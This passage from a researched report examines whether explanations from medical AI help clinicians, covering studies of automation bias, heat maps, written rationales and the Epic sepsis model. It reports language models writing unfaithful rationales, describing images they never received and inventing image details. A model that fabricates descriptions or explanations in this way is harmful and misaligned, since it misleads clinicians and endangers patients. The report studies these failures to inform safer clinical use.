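A model may also recognise the answer to a familiar exam question and then write reasoning that looks like a diagnosis. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by replacing the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". If the correct option had been "Reassurance", for example, a model that had worked out that the patient needed only reassurance should have chosen the new option. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 questions. The researchers asked all six models to reason step by step.

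| Model | Correct, original questions | Correct, changed questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% |

The drops in score suggest that the models often relied on seeing a familiar answer. But "None of the other answers" is an awkward option, because choosing it means rejecting all the others. The researchers did not test how many points physicians would lose. They also scored only the answers, so the test gives a reason to doubt the rationales but does not measure their faithfulness.

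Bedi and colleagues tested these models in March and April 2025, and companies have since replaced them. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy, so later reasoning models may well do better.

### Describing an X-ray that isn't there

A rationale about an image can fail more obviously. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research gave models multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* with and without their images. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6%, and the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 fell by similar amounts. Answering correctly without the image is not necessarily a fault, because the written case often contains enough information to suggest the diagnosis.

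The researchers therefore selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 still got 37.7% right with text alone, where guessing would give 20%. When they replaced all the wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions, its score dropped to 20%. It had apparently been using associations between particular questions and sets of options. GPT-4o usually declined to answer, as a doctor would want, and so scored only 3.4%.

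In another test, the researchers replaced the image in 40 questions with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. Some of the new images may have been harder to read, but the models probably also kept choosing answers they associated with the question. The researchers also found explanations that supported correct answers with details that were not in the image, and explanations that described images the models had never received.

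Newer models do this too. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models about images without supplying any. On average, the models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing chest X-rays, skin photographs and other medical images, 200 times for each type. It often reported no abnormality or gave no diagnosis, but overall it more often named a disease, such as a heart attack or melanoma. If an upload failed unnoticed, a patient could get a detailed report on a photograph the model never received.

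Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions and answers from a large set about chest X-rays. On questions from the set that were left out of training, it exploited patterns in the wording and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from those written for real X-rays. A convincing description of an X-ray is therefore not evidence that a model used the X-ray.

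*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that, in tests with ten base models, training reduced such answers to blank or unrelated images from 45–88% to 3–18%. A model given the correct image can still misdescribe it. In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) propose testing for this by altering chest X-rays and the accompanying text in controlled ways.

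### Useful without being faithful

Some researchers reply that a doctor doesn't need to know how the model reached its answer if she can check the reasons it gives. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation doesn't describe how the model reached the diagnosis, but it can still help a doctor decide whether the diagnosis is right. Mathematicians likewise check the steps of a proof without asking how anyone thought of it.

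This is a strong argument for explanations of the disease. The doctor can examine the calf, look at the X-ray and read about clots. If the rationale reminds her that a clot can cause fever, it has helped her, whatever led the model to write it.

A medical rationale is weaker than a proof, though, because every step can be true and the conclusion still false. The unfaithful rationale for the woman with the swollen calf would pass every check, and so would an equally good one for pneumonia. Checking the steps can reveal a false statement, but not that the model chose between two defensible diagnoses because of the night doctor's opinion. Barez and colleagues warn that useful explanations can hide systematic errors in this way. Checking also takes time and knowledge, and it is a separate question whether doctors do it well when the prose is persuasive.

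Citations make some of the checking easier. A doctor can look up a cited trial and see whether it exists, supports the statement, and included patients like hers. She can't tell from the citation whether the model used the trial to reach its answer or added it afterwards.

Developers can test whether a model uses a source by removing it. *CUE-R* (2026) did this with general-knowledge questions that GPT-5.2 answered using retrieved documents. The model got 69 of 100 questions right with the original documents, 48 when a useful document was removed and 49 when it was replaced. Adding a duplicate made little difference, so the model was using what the documents said. A hospital could run the same test on a system that cites guidelines, though a model can rely on a guideline that is out of date.

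A doctor can run a small version of this test herself by deleting the night doctor's impression from the note and asking again in a new conversation. Answers sometimes change for no clear reason, so she should ask a few times with each note. If the diagnosis consistently changes when the impression is removed, she should not count the model as a second opinion.

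## Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

Even a faithful explanation protects a patient only if someone acts on it. If a heat map correctly highlights the word PORTABLE, the doctor still has to notice it, take it as a reason to doubt the pneumonia score, and go back to her own findings. The last premise of the argument from checking is that clinicians take these steps.

The main obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a test in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion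 was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Ideally, an explanation leads clinicians to rely on a system appropriately, following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Higher average accuracy doesn't show that this has happened, because if a system is right more often than a clinician, anything that makes her follow it more will raise her average, even if she never catches an error. Researchers therefore need to report results separately for cases where the system's advice was right and cases where it was wrong.

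### Heat maps that showed the bias

The 2023 study of 457 American clinicians came close to testing the premise directly. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states read about patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs no longer work well enough. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and three with predictions from a model that researchers had deliberately biased. About half also saw heat maps with the predictions.

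University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which the researchers trained to predict a patient's age from the X-ray. They presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia, so patients aged 80 or over received high pneumonia scores. The heat maps revealed the bad reason for these scores by highlighting signs of age, such as bone density, instead of the lungs.

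Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The accurate model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps. The heat maps thus recovered about a fifth of the loss, but that difference could be due to chance. Their true effect with the biased models could plausibly range from lowering accuracy by another 2.7 points to raising it by 7.2.

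The width of this range is the study's main weakness. Each clinician saw only three biased predictions, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. But even the top of the range is well short of 11.3 points, so the heat maps are unlikely to have undone the harm.

One possible reason is that a highlighted spine doesn't show that the model relied on age. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, says that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means before it can help them. A clinician who knows that heat maps are often imprecise might assume that this one had missed the lungs. A sentence stating that the score depended on the patient's age might have worked better, but the researchers did not test one.

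Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which healthcare professionals evaluated explanations. Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured decisions, 23 reported an improvement, but about two thirds of the 51 studies involved ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers rated only eight of the 51 as having a low risk of bias.

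Three of these eight bear directly on diagnosis, and none found a clear benefit from explanations:

- Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a heat map as well. The last difference could be due to chance.
- Among 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer, more detailed explanations did not affect trust but made diagnoses less accurate.
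- In an emergency department, 45 physicians received predictions and heat maps while treating real patients. The model was accurate, but they did not change their diagnoses.

The emergency physicians, like the Copenhagen dispatchers, show that clinicians can also fail to act on good advice. The main result of the physicians' study didn't involve wrong advice, and most of the other studies in the review weren't designed to test whether clinicians catch it either. Only six of the 51 explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians safer from AI errors. Two found that they did, two found that they made things worse, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the two negative studies, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions that the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

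### The break-even point for written reasons

Clinicians can read the reason directly in a written explanation, instead of having to infer it from an image with the spine highlighted. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, measured the effect of written explanations on 257 Chinese medical students in their fourth to sixth years. For each of 15 patients, the students divided 100 percentage points among five medication options, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. Half of the students also saw GPT-4o's reasons.

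GPT-4o was right in 73.4% of cases, while the students had scored 61.7% on similar questions on their own. In the main results, accuracy is the share of points a student gave to the correct medicine. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 when the advice was wrong.

Whether explanations help on average then depends on how often the AI is right:

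net gain = a × g − (1 − a) × h

Here a is the AI's accuracy, g is the gain when it is right and h is the harm when it is wrong. At 73% accuracy, the net gain is 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3 points. Setting the formula to zero gives the break-even accuracy:

h / (g + h) = 4.9 / 11.2 = 44%

Explanations would have made the students less accurate on average if the system had been right less than 44% of the time. If the two effects stayed the same, explanations from a system that was right 83% of the time, as Microsoft's was on hard cases, would raise the students' accuracy by an average of 4.4 points.

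A system with good overall accuracy can still fall below the break-even point for some patients. The classifier that relied on chest drains did worst on patients who had a collapsed lung but no drain. If a system were right about only 30% of such patients, the same formula implies that explanations would lower their doctors' accuracy by 1.5 points, even if they helped with everyone else. The formula also counts all errors equally, although some wrong drugs do far more damage than others.

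The break-even figure varies between versions of the paper. Khanna, Wang and colleagues' *AI Transparency Paradox*, another version, reports a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6 for the same number of students and decisions, which would put the break-even accuracy at 52%. It also reports a net gain of 3.2 points, but its other figures give only about 1.9.

Both versions suggest that the students did not use the explanations to tell good advice from bad. When the explained advice was correct, they shifted their points as if GPT-4o were right 88% of the time, and when the advice was wrong, as if GPT-4o were right 79% of the time. Both figures are above GPT-4o's true accuracy. Khanna and colleagues argue that the students took a well-written explanation as a sign of a correct answer, even though a language model can explain a wrong answer just as fluently.

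Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found worse results for beginners in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. Their trial gave 25 exam-style questions to 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical training. A third of the students saw correct AI explanations, a third saw plausible but misleading ones, and a third saw none.

In *Study*, a news report on the trial, Solan (2026) gives the students' scores as 23% with correct explanations, 9% with misleading ones and 21% with none. Both kinds of explanation raised students' confidence by almost the same amount. When students in the misleading group got a question wrong, 70% of the time they had chosen the option the explanation favoured.

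A score of 21% is about what guessing among five options would give, so these students had little knowledge to check anything against. Oddly, they followed wrong explanations but gained almost nothing from right ones. Because every explanation in one group was misleading, the trial shows how persuasive a bad explanation can be, but it doesn't measure how much harm to expect from a system that is usually right.

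### Lay people and physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Nature Medicine*) compared several kinds of explanation. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, both with and without AI advice. The AI was right for ten photographs and wrong for two. Some participants saw only its answer and confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model.

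Written explanations raised accuracy the most when the AI was right and lowered it the most when the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, its answer alone raised accuracy by 8.6 points, and its answer with a written explanation raised it by 13.4. When the AI was wrong, its answer alone lowered accuracy by 14.6 points, and its answer with a written explanation lowered it by 21.1. The effects of heat maps and similar images fell between these in both cases.

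Written explanations still had the best average, 7.7 points against 4.8 for the answer alone, because the AI was right five times out of six. Adding the explanation gained 4.8 points when the AI was right and lost 6.5 when it was wrong, so explanations help on average only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time.

The misleading explanations rarely contained made-up details. In one example, the AI labeled a harmless mole a melanoma, and the explanation cited the mole's mismatched halves. Irregular moles do look like that, but someone without training could not know how much weight to give the feature.

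In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin conditions. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy changed little with any kind of explanation, and the researchers conclude that physicians are resilient to its errors. In Zewe's report for MIT, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the study's lead author, Orson Xu, says that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person may use the explanation to form an opinion.

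That may be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could hardly have lowered their score. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestions were right, so their accuracy could fall much further.

Explanations did not help the physicians when the AI was right, either. The AI's answer alone raised their accuracy by about 26 points and the written explanation raised it by about 18, though this difference could be due to chance. But with written explanations, the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than it had without AI, which could help them decide when to ask a dermatologist.

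### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

The most favourable result comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' experience. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and a CT or MRI scan. One group worked without AI. The others received a short answer from GPT-4, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

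Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a short answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists notice GPT-4's mistakes.

However, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised its diagnostic accuracy to 80%, from 75% with short answers. That difference could account for up to about five of the 7.2 points. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was right. But it had no significant effect when they looked only at cases in which all three kinds of advice were right or all three were wrong. Accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the short answer. The researchers note that this comparison leaves out the cases in which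 AI support made the most difference.

In the same study, when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the short answer. The longer reasoning did not help them reject wrong advice more often than the short answer did. It did better only compared with the list, where the figure was 80.0%. When GPT-4 was right, radiologists agreed with it 91% to 94% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 81% to 90% with the short answer.

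The reasoning seems to have helped radiologists accept good advice without making bad advice much harder to reject. This is useful, but GPT-4 alone was still more accurate than any group of radiologists. Radiologists who accepted its correct answers and caught its mistakes should have been at least as accurate as GPT-4.

### Average accuracy and appropriate reliance

The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between giving an explanation with the AI's answer and giving the answer alone. For the trial by Teng and colleagues, the comparison is with no explanation.

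| Study | Participants | Explanation | AI right | AI wrong | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 457 hospital clinicians | Heat map | +1.5 (accurate model) | +2.3 (biased model; may be chance) | Three biased predictions each |
| Khanna and colleagues | 257 medical students | Written | +6.3 | −4.9 | Students, exam questions |
| Xu and colleagues | 623 lay people | Written | +4.8 | −6.5 | Photographs only |
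| Xu and colleagues | 153 physicians | Written | −8.1 over all cases (may be chance) | About 0 | 11.5% accuracy without AI |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists | Step by step | +7.2 over all cases | Wrong advice rejected about as often | Explained advice was right more often |
| Teng and colleagues | 111 medical students | Written | +2 | −12 | Scores close to guessing |

If explanations helped clinicians catch errors, the "AI wrong" column should show a clear gain. The only positive number in that column is for the Michigan heat maps, and it may be due to chance.

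Citations might be safer than reasons alone, because a physician can read the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 questions, then saw the answer from CORA, an AI system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The physicians judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

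The physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. Chanda and colleagues measured appropriate reliance with two rates. When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to CORA's answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. With perfectly appropriate reliance, both rates would be 100%.

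Whether physicians followed advice depended on whether they thought the cited sources supported it. They adopted correct advice in 76.9% of cases when they thought at least one source supported it, and in 34.0% when they thought none did. Physicians who started with the right answer kept it despite wrong advice in 92.0% of cases when no source seemed to support that advice, but in only 34.8% (8 of 23) when one did.

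It was reasonable for the physicians to trust the citations. In disagreements where either the physician or CORA was right, CORA was right 84% of the time if the physician found a source supportive and 67% of the time otherwise. But the citations misled physicians when a source seemed supportive and CORA was wrong.

The study can't show that the citations caused these decisions, because no group saw CORA's answers without them. The physicians who made the decisions also rated the sources, and those already inclined to change their minds may have given higher ratings. The figures on resisting wrong advice come from only 48 decisions.

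*Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compared written explanations with heat maps for chest X-rays, found that when the AI was wrong, correct explanations misled users into agreeing with it. As with the woman with the swollen calf, checking each statement in the explanation would not expose the error.

### Why the results differ

Expertise explains some of the differences. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested how physicians and students diagnose middle-ear infections using an invented AI system. On its measure of automation bias, where a value above 1 means the AI misleads people, medical students scored 1.4 and physicians with at least 11 years' experience scored 0.9. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* gave X-ray readers a heat map and the AI's decision. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points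 among students.

Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* likewise credits clinical experience for the physicians' resilience in the dermatology study, since 320 medical students relied on the AI more in the same task. But part of that comparison is doubtful, because the researchers called participants "deferential" if they got every case wrong that the AI got wrong. Someone who can't recognise a rash will get it wrong with or without AI, so less skilled participants would look more deferential even if they ignored the advice.

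Knowledge also protects people less from AI errors if they doubt what they know. Khanna and colleagues singled out students who knew a lot but were suitably unsure of themselves. These are the students one would most want to listen to when a system makes a mistake, but explanations lowered their scores by 12.4 points when the AI was wrong and raised them by only 3.6 when it was right. The AI would have to be right 78% of the time for explanations to break even, and GPT-4o was right less often, so explanations slightly lowered these students' average score.

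The format of the advice also matters. Radiologists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues followed wrong advice most often when it came as a list of alternative diagnoses, although such a list ought to encourage doubt. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so physicians stop thinking of others. The list also ranked a wrong diagnosis first in seven of the 20 cases, while the other formats gave four or five wrong answers, and the extra cases may have been especially misleading.

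Giving probabilities did not solve the problem either. Some of Khanna and colleagues' students saw advice such as "70% atorvastatin, 30% fenofibrate" instead of a single drug. When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered their scores by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 points for students who saw only one recommendation. The researchers think that the percentages left students uncertain and that the explanation then removed this uncertainty, whether or not the advice was right.

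Hospitals can more easily control when clinicians see the AI's advice. In the dermatology study, some participants answered before seeing the advice, while others saw it first. Among physicians with written explanations, seeing the advice first raised the share of deferential participants by 19 percentage points. Among lay people, the average increase was 8.4 points, which could be due to chance. Zewe reports that the researchers suggest having users commit to a diagnosis before the AI points out other conditions to consider.

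Answering first can make the AI's suggestions less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which early suggestions made physicians more accurate, while suggestions made after they had formed a hypothesis barely helped. In the dermatology study, however, final accuracy was about the same in either order. Answering first also doesn't guarantee independence. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all wrote down their own answers first and still abandoned some that were right.

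Explanations may work better if designers build them to provoke disagreement. Of the two imaging studies in which explanations made clinicians safer, one deliberately made the AI's advice harder to accept, and the other presented contrasting explanations. For the woman with the white patch, a system could present the case for pneumonia next to the case for a clot, so that the doctor would know which findings to look for, such as a swollen calf, before deciding. Two studies are too few to show that this works in general.

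Training might also help. In *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) compare the trial by Teng and colleagues with a year-long study of 372 senior medical students who used AI on hospital wards under supervision. Students who used it more actively later reported a better understanding of AI, and those who reported a better understanding tended to score higher for critical thinking. Ong and colleagues suggest that supervision and active work on real cases may explain the better result. But the students rated themselves, and nobody tested whether they caught more errors.

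### Learning from patients that the AI is wrong

Clinicians may not need an explanation to catch errors if they can learn from results. The intensive care staff in the Australian interviews expected to learn from experience how often an alert was right. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this kind of learning in two experiments with a total of 223 physicians.

Each physician decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, and saw after each decision whether the patient recovered. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

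The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but they gave it 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 in one group and 47.2 in the other, though the correct rating was zero in both. People often credit a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway, so the AI may not have caused the high ratings. But the difference between the groups must come from the labels, since the patients differed in no other way.

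The physicians knew nothing about the disease except what they could learn from the labels and the recoveries, so it was reasonable to start by trusting the labels. Real doctors would know more about their patients, but these physicians saw every result immediately and had no other work to do. A nurse on a ward may not learn a patient's outcome until days later, and if she acted on an alert, she can't see what would have happened had she ignored it.

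## Whether proof of accuracy can replace explanation

If explanations rarely help clinicians catch a system's errors, hospitals could stop asking for them and demand better evidence that the system works. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) take this position in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They doubt that current explanation methods can create trust, reveal how a system reaches its outputs or reduce bias in decisions about individual patients.

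Some argue that clinicians should ask for validation instead of explanations. In their view, a woman with pneumonia needs the right diagnosis, whether or not anyone can explain how a computer reached it. Testing shows how often a system is right. The explanations now available for single outputs can misdescribe the system, so they are poor evidence that a particular output is right.

They call for validation in as many different populations as possible, with proof that patients' health improves and that marginalised groups do not fare worse (quoted in Holm, 2023, *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*). They accept that explanations can help developers, but they object to showing clinicians an explanation as a reason to accept or reject one output.

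*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic et al., 2021) adds that such explanations produce "ersatz understanding". A doctor who has seen a heat map may wrongly believe she understands the model, and she might be more careful if she knew she didn't.

### Trusting a process because it is reliable

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, base this position on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, someone who looks out of the window can be justified in believing that it is raining without knowing how eyes work.

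Their example is an imaginary system called dose-AI, which calculates chemotherapy doses. Hospital staff are justified in trusting a dose if the system is usually right, even if nobody can follow the calculation. Evidence of reliability can come from comparing the system's outputs with known solutions and experimental data, checking that its results are not an artefact of how the model was built, reviewing how well earlier systems worked, and asking experts to judge it.

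Durán and Jongsma also argue that explaining a black box only moves the problem to the explanation. A heat map comes from a second calculation that the doctor can't follow, so she needs a reason to trust that too. This is a good argument against accepting heat maps without testing them, but reliabilism applies to explanation methods as well. If a method correctly identified the planted shortcut in 95 of 100 test models, a doctor could trust it without following its calculation. Common methods have done much worse in such tests, but a future method might succeed. Durán and Jongsma themselves count transparency as a further sign of reliability.

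A more serious difficulty for reliabilism is deciding which process's reliability counts. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Suppose dose-AI is right for 98% of all patients but only 80% of children with kidney disease. A doctor who uses it to treat such a child is using a process that is 98% reliable and also one that is 80% reliable. She needs the lower figure, but she will have it only if someone has tested dose-AI on that group.

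### The charge of a double standard

*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case for and against explanations in intensive care. One argument against requiring them is that doctors already use laboratory tests and MRI scanners without fully understanding how they work. Doctors also decide whom to admit to intensive care partly by intuition, which may include biases they don't notice. It seems unfair to require explanations from software when nobody requires them from an experienced colleague.

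Durán and Jongsma similarly argue that doctors can be responsible for how they use a black box, because they are already responsible for mistakes they make with an MRI scanner, although few could explain its inner workings.

The scanner comparison has the same weakness as London's comparison with aspirin and lithium. Engineers understand the physics of the scanner even if the doctor does not, and they can warn her that a metal implant will distort the image around it. Nobody can list for her everything that will mislead a classifier. The scanner also leaves her to interpret the image, whereas a classifier supplies the interpretation.

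The comparison with intuition is stronger. An experienced doctor may insist that a patient looks seriously ill without being able to say why, and her colleagues will often act on it. If the software has a better record than she does, it is inconsistent to reject only the software. However, her bias affects her own patients, while hundreds of hospitals may use the same software and make the same mistake. This justifies stricter standards for software, but those could be standards for testing rather than explanation.

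### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known test of whether validation is enough involves a model that predicts sepsis, which contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Epic Systems, whose patient-record software more than half of American hospitals use, released the model in 2018. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 or 20 minutes. The model uses about 50 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and medication orders, according to Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*.

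Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They found an AUC of 0.63. They also counted what would happen if staff received an alert at a score of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range:

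- The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%).
- It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%).
- It caught the other 843, so about 12% of alerts were right.
- Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received antibiotics in time.

The last figure matters most for patients, because the model could have helped those 183 the most. Staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts to find each one.

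University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an explanation from Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers. Epic used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis and dated its onset from the doctor's first response, such as ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this mattered by calculating the model's performance at three points, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The last row of the table includes only scores from before doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

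| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before doctors ordered any of these tests or treatments | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered something on the list before the patient met the criteria, so for most patients a later alert would have come after doctors already suspected sepsis.

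Part of the fall happened because the hospital's records contain less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that did not use doctors' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that its reliance on doctors' orders made the drop larger.

### What explanations could and could not have revealed

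Explanations beside the alerts wouldn't have revealed that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases, because the missed patients triggered no alert and so had no explanation to question. Explanations wouldn't have revealed the number of false alarms either. If an alert had listed a fast pulse, a high temperature and an order for antibiotics, a nurse would probably have found it reasonable whether or not the patient had sepsis.

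But a readable account of the whole model could have shown, before any hospital used it, that it relied on doctors' orders. The original model was a form of logistic regression and was hard to inspect mainly because it was proprietary. A doctor who saw that ordering antibiotics raised the score would have realised that the score might reflect her own suspicion. With this shortcut, the model would have reached an AUC of 0.87 in a test that counted scores from the whole stay.

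Kamran and colleagues knew that the model's inputs included antibiotics, so they designed a test that removed the advantage this gave it. Knowing what a model uses can thus help researchers choose which test to run, as the heat maps did for the COVID-19 classifiers.

Abgrall and colleagues describe a similar discovery in a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. Researchers examined how the model worked and found that a visit from a priest strongly predicted imminent death. The priest comes because others already expect the patient to die. Using these visits would have improved the model's score in a test on more patients from the same hospital, but any doctor who saw them on a list of the model's factors would recognise the problem.

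A model with a poor AUC may still be useful. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, randomly assigned emergency patients to standard sepsis care or to care in which staff also saw Epic's warning. Siwicki quotes Epic's director of nursing informatics as saying that, with the warning, patients with sepsis received antibiotics almost an hour sooner, left hospital earlier and lived longer. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which the model did not speed up antibiotics. Doctors and pharmacists at MetroHealth had agreed how to respond to a warning, which may have helped as much as the prediction did.

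### The revised model

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis algorithm that adds together many small decision trees, which makes it harder to read than the original. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Epic also adopted the international definition of sepsis.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When they counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

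This is the best evidence in the sepsis case for putting validation first. Researchers found a serious fault by testing the model, the developer revised it, and further tests showed that the fault was largely gone, although the new model is less readable. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still had the old one.

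The new model also needs different alert thresholds at different sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would need a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare a threshold of 37. At these settings, between 13% and 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. The results also exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because Epic considers the scores too variable at that stage. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases were in this group.

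*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) studied the new version at three Boston-area hospitals, where it calculated scores but did not show them to staff. The model had a good AUC, 0.86, but most of its alerts were false at the score Epic recommended for initial testing. Out of 1,000 hospital stays, about 33 involved sepsis. The model flagged about 20 of these (62%) and about 120 of the other 967 (12.4%), so only about 20 of the 140 alerts were right.

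Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUC of 0.86 in the usual way, from each patient's highest score. For patients who developed sepsis, this method counts only the last eight hours before it began, so it ignores false alarms earlier in their stay. When the researchers tested whether each hour's score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the average AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The Boston hospitals had not adjusted the model to their own patients. The other four health systems had, and they did better on a similar measure, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85.

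### New hospitals, later years and unusual patients

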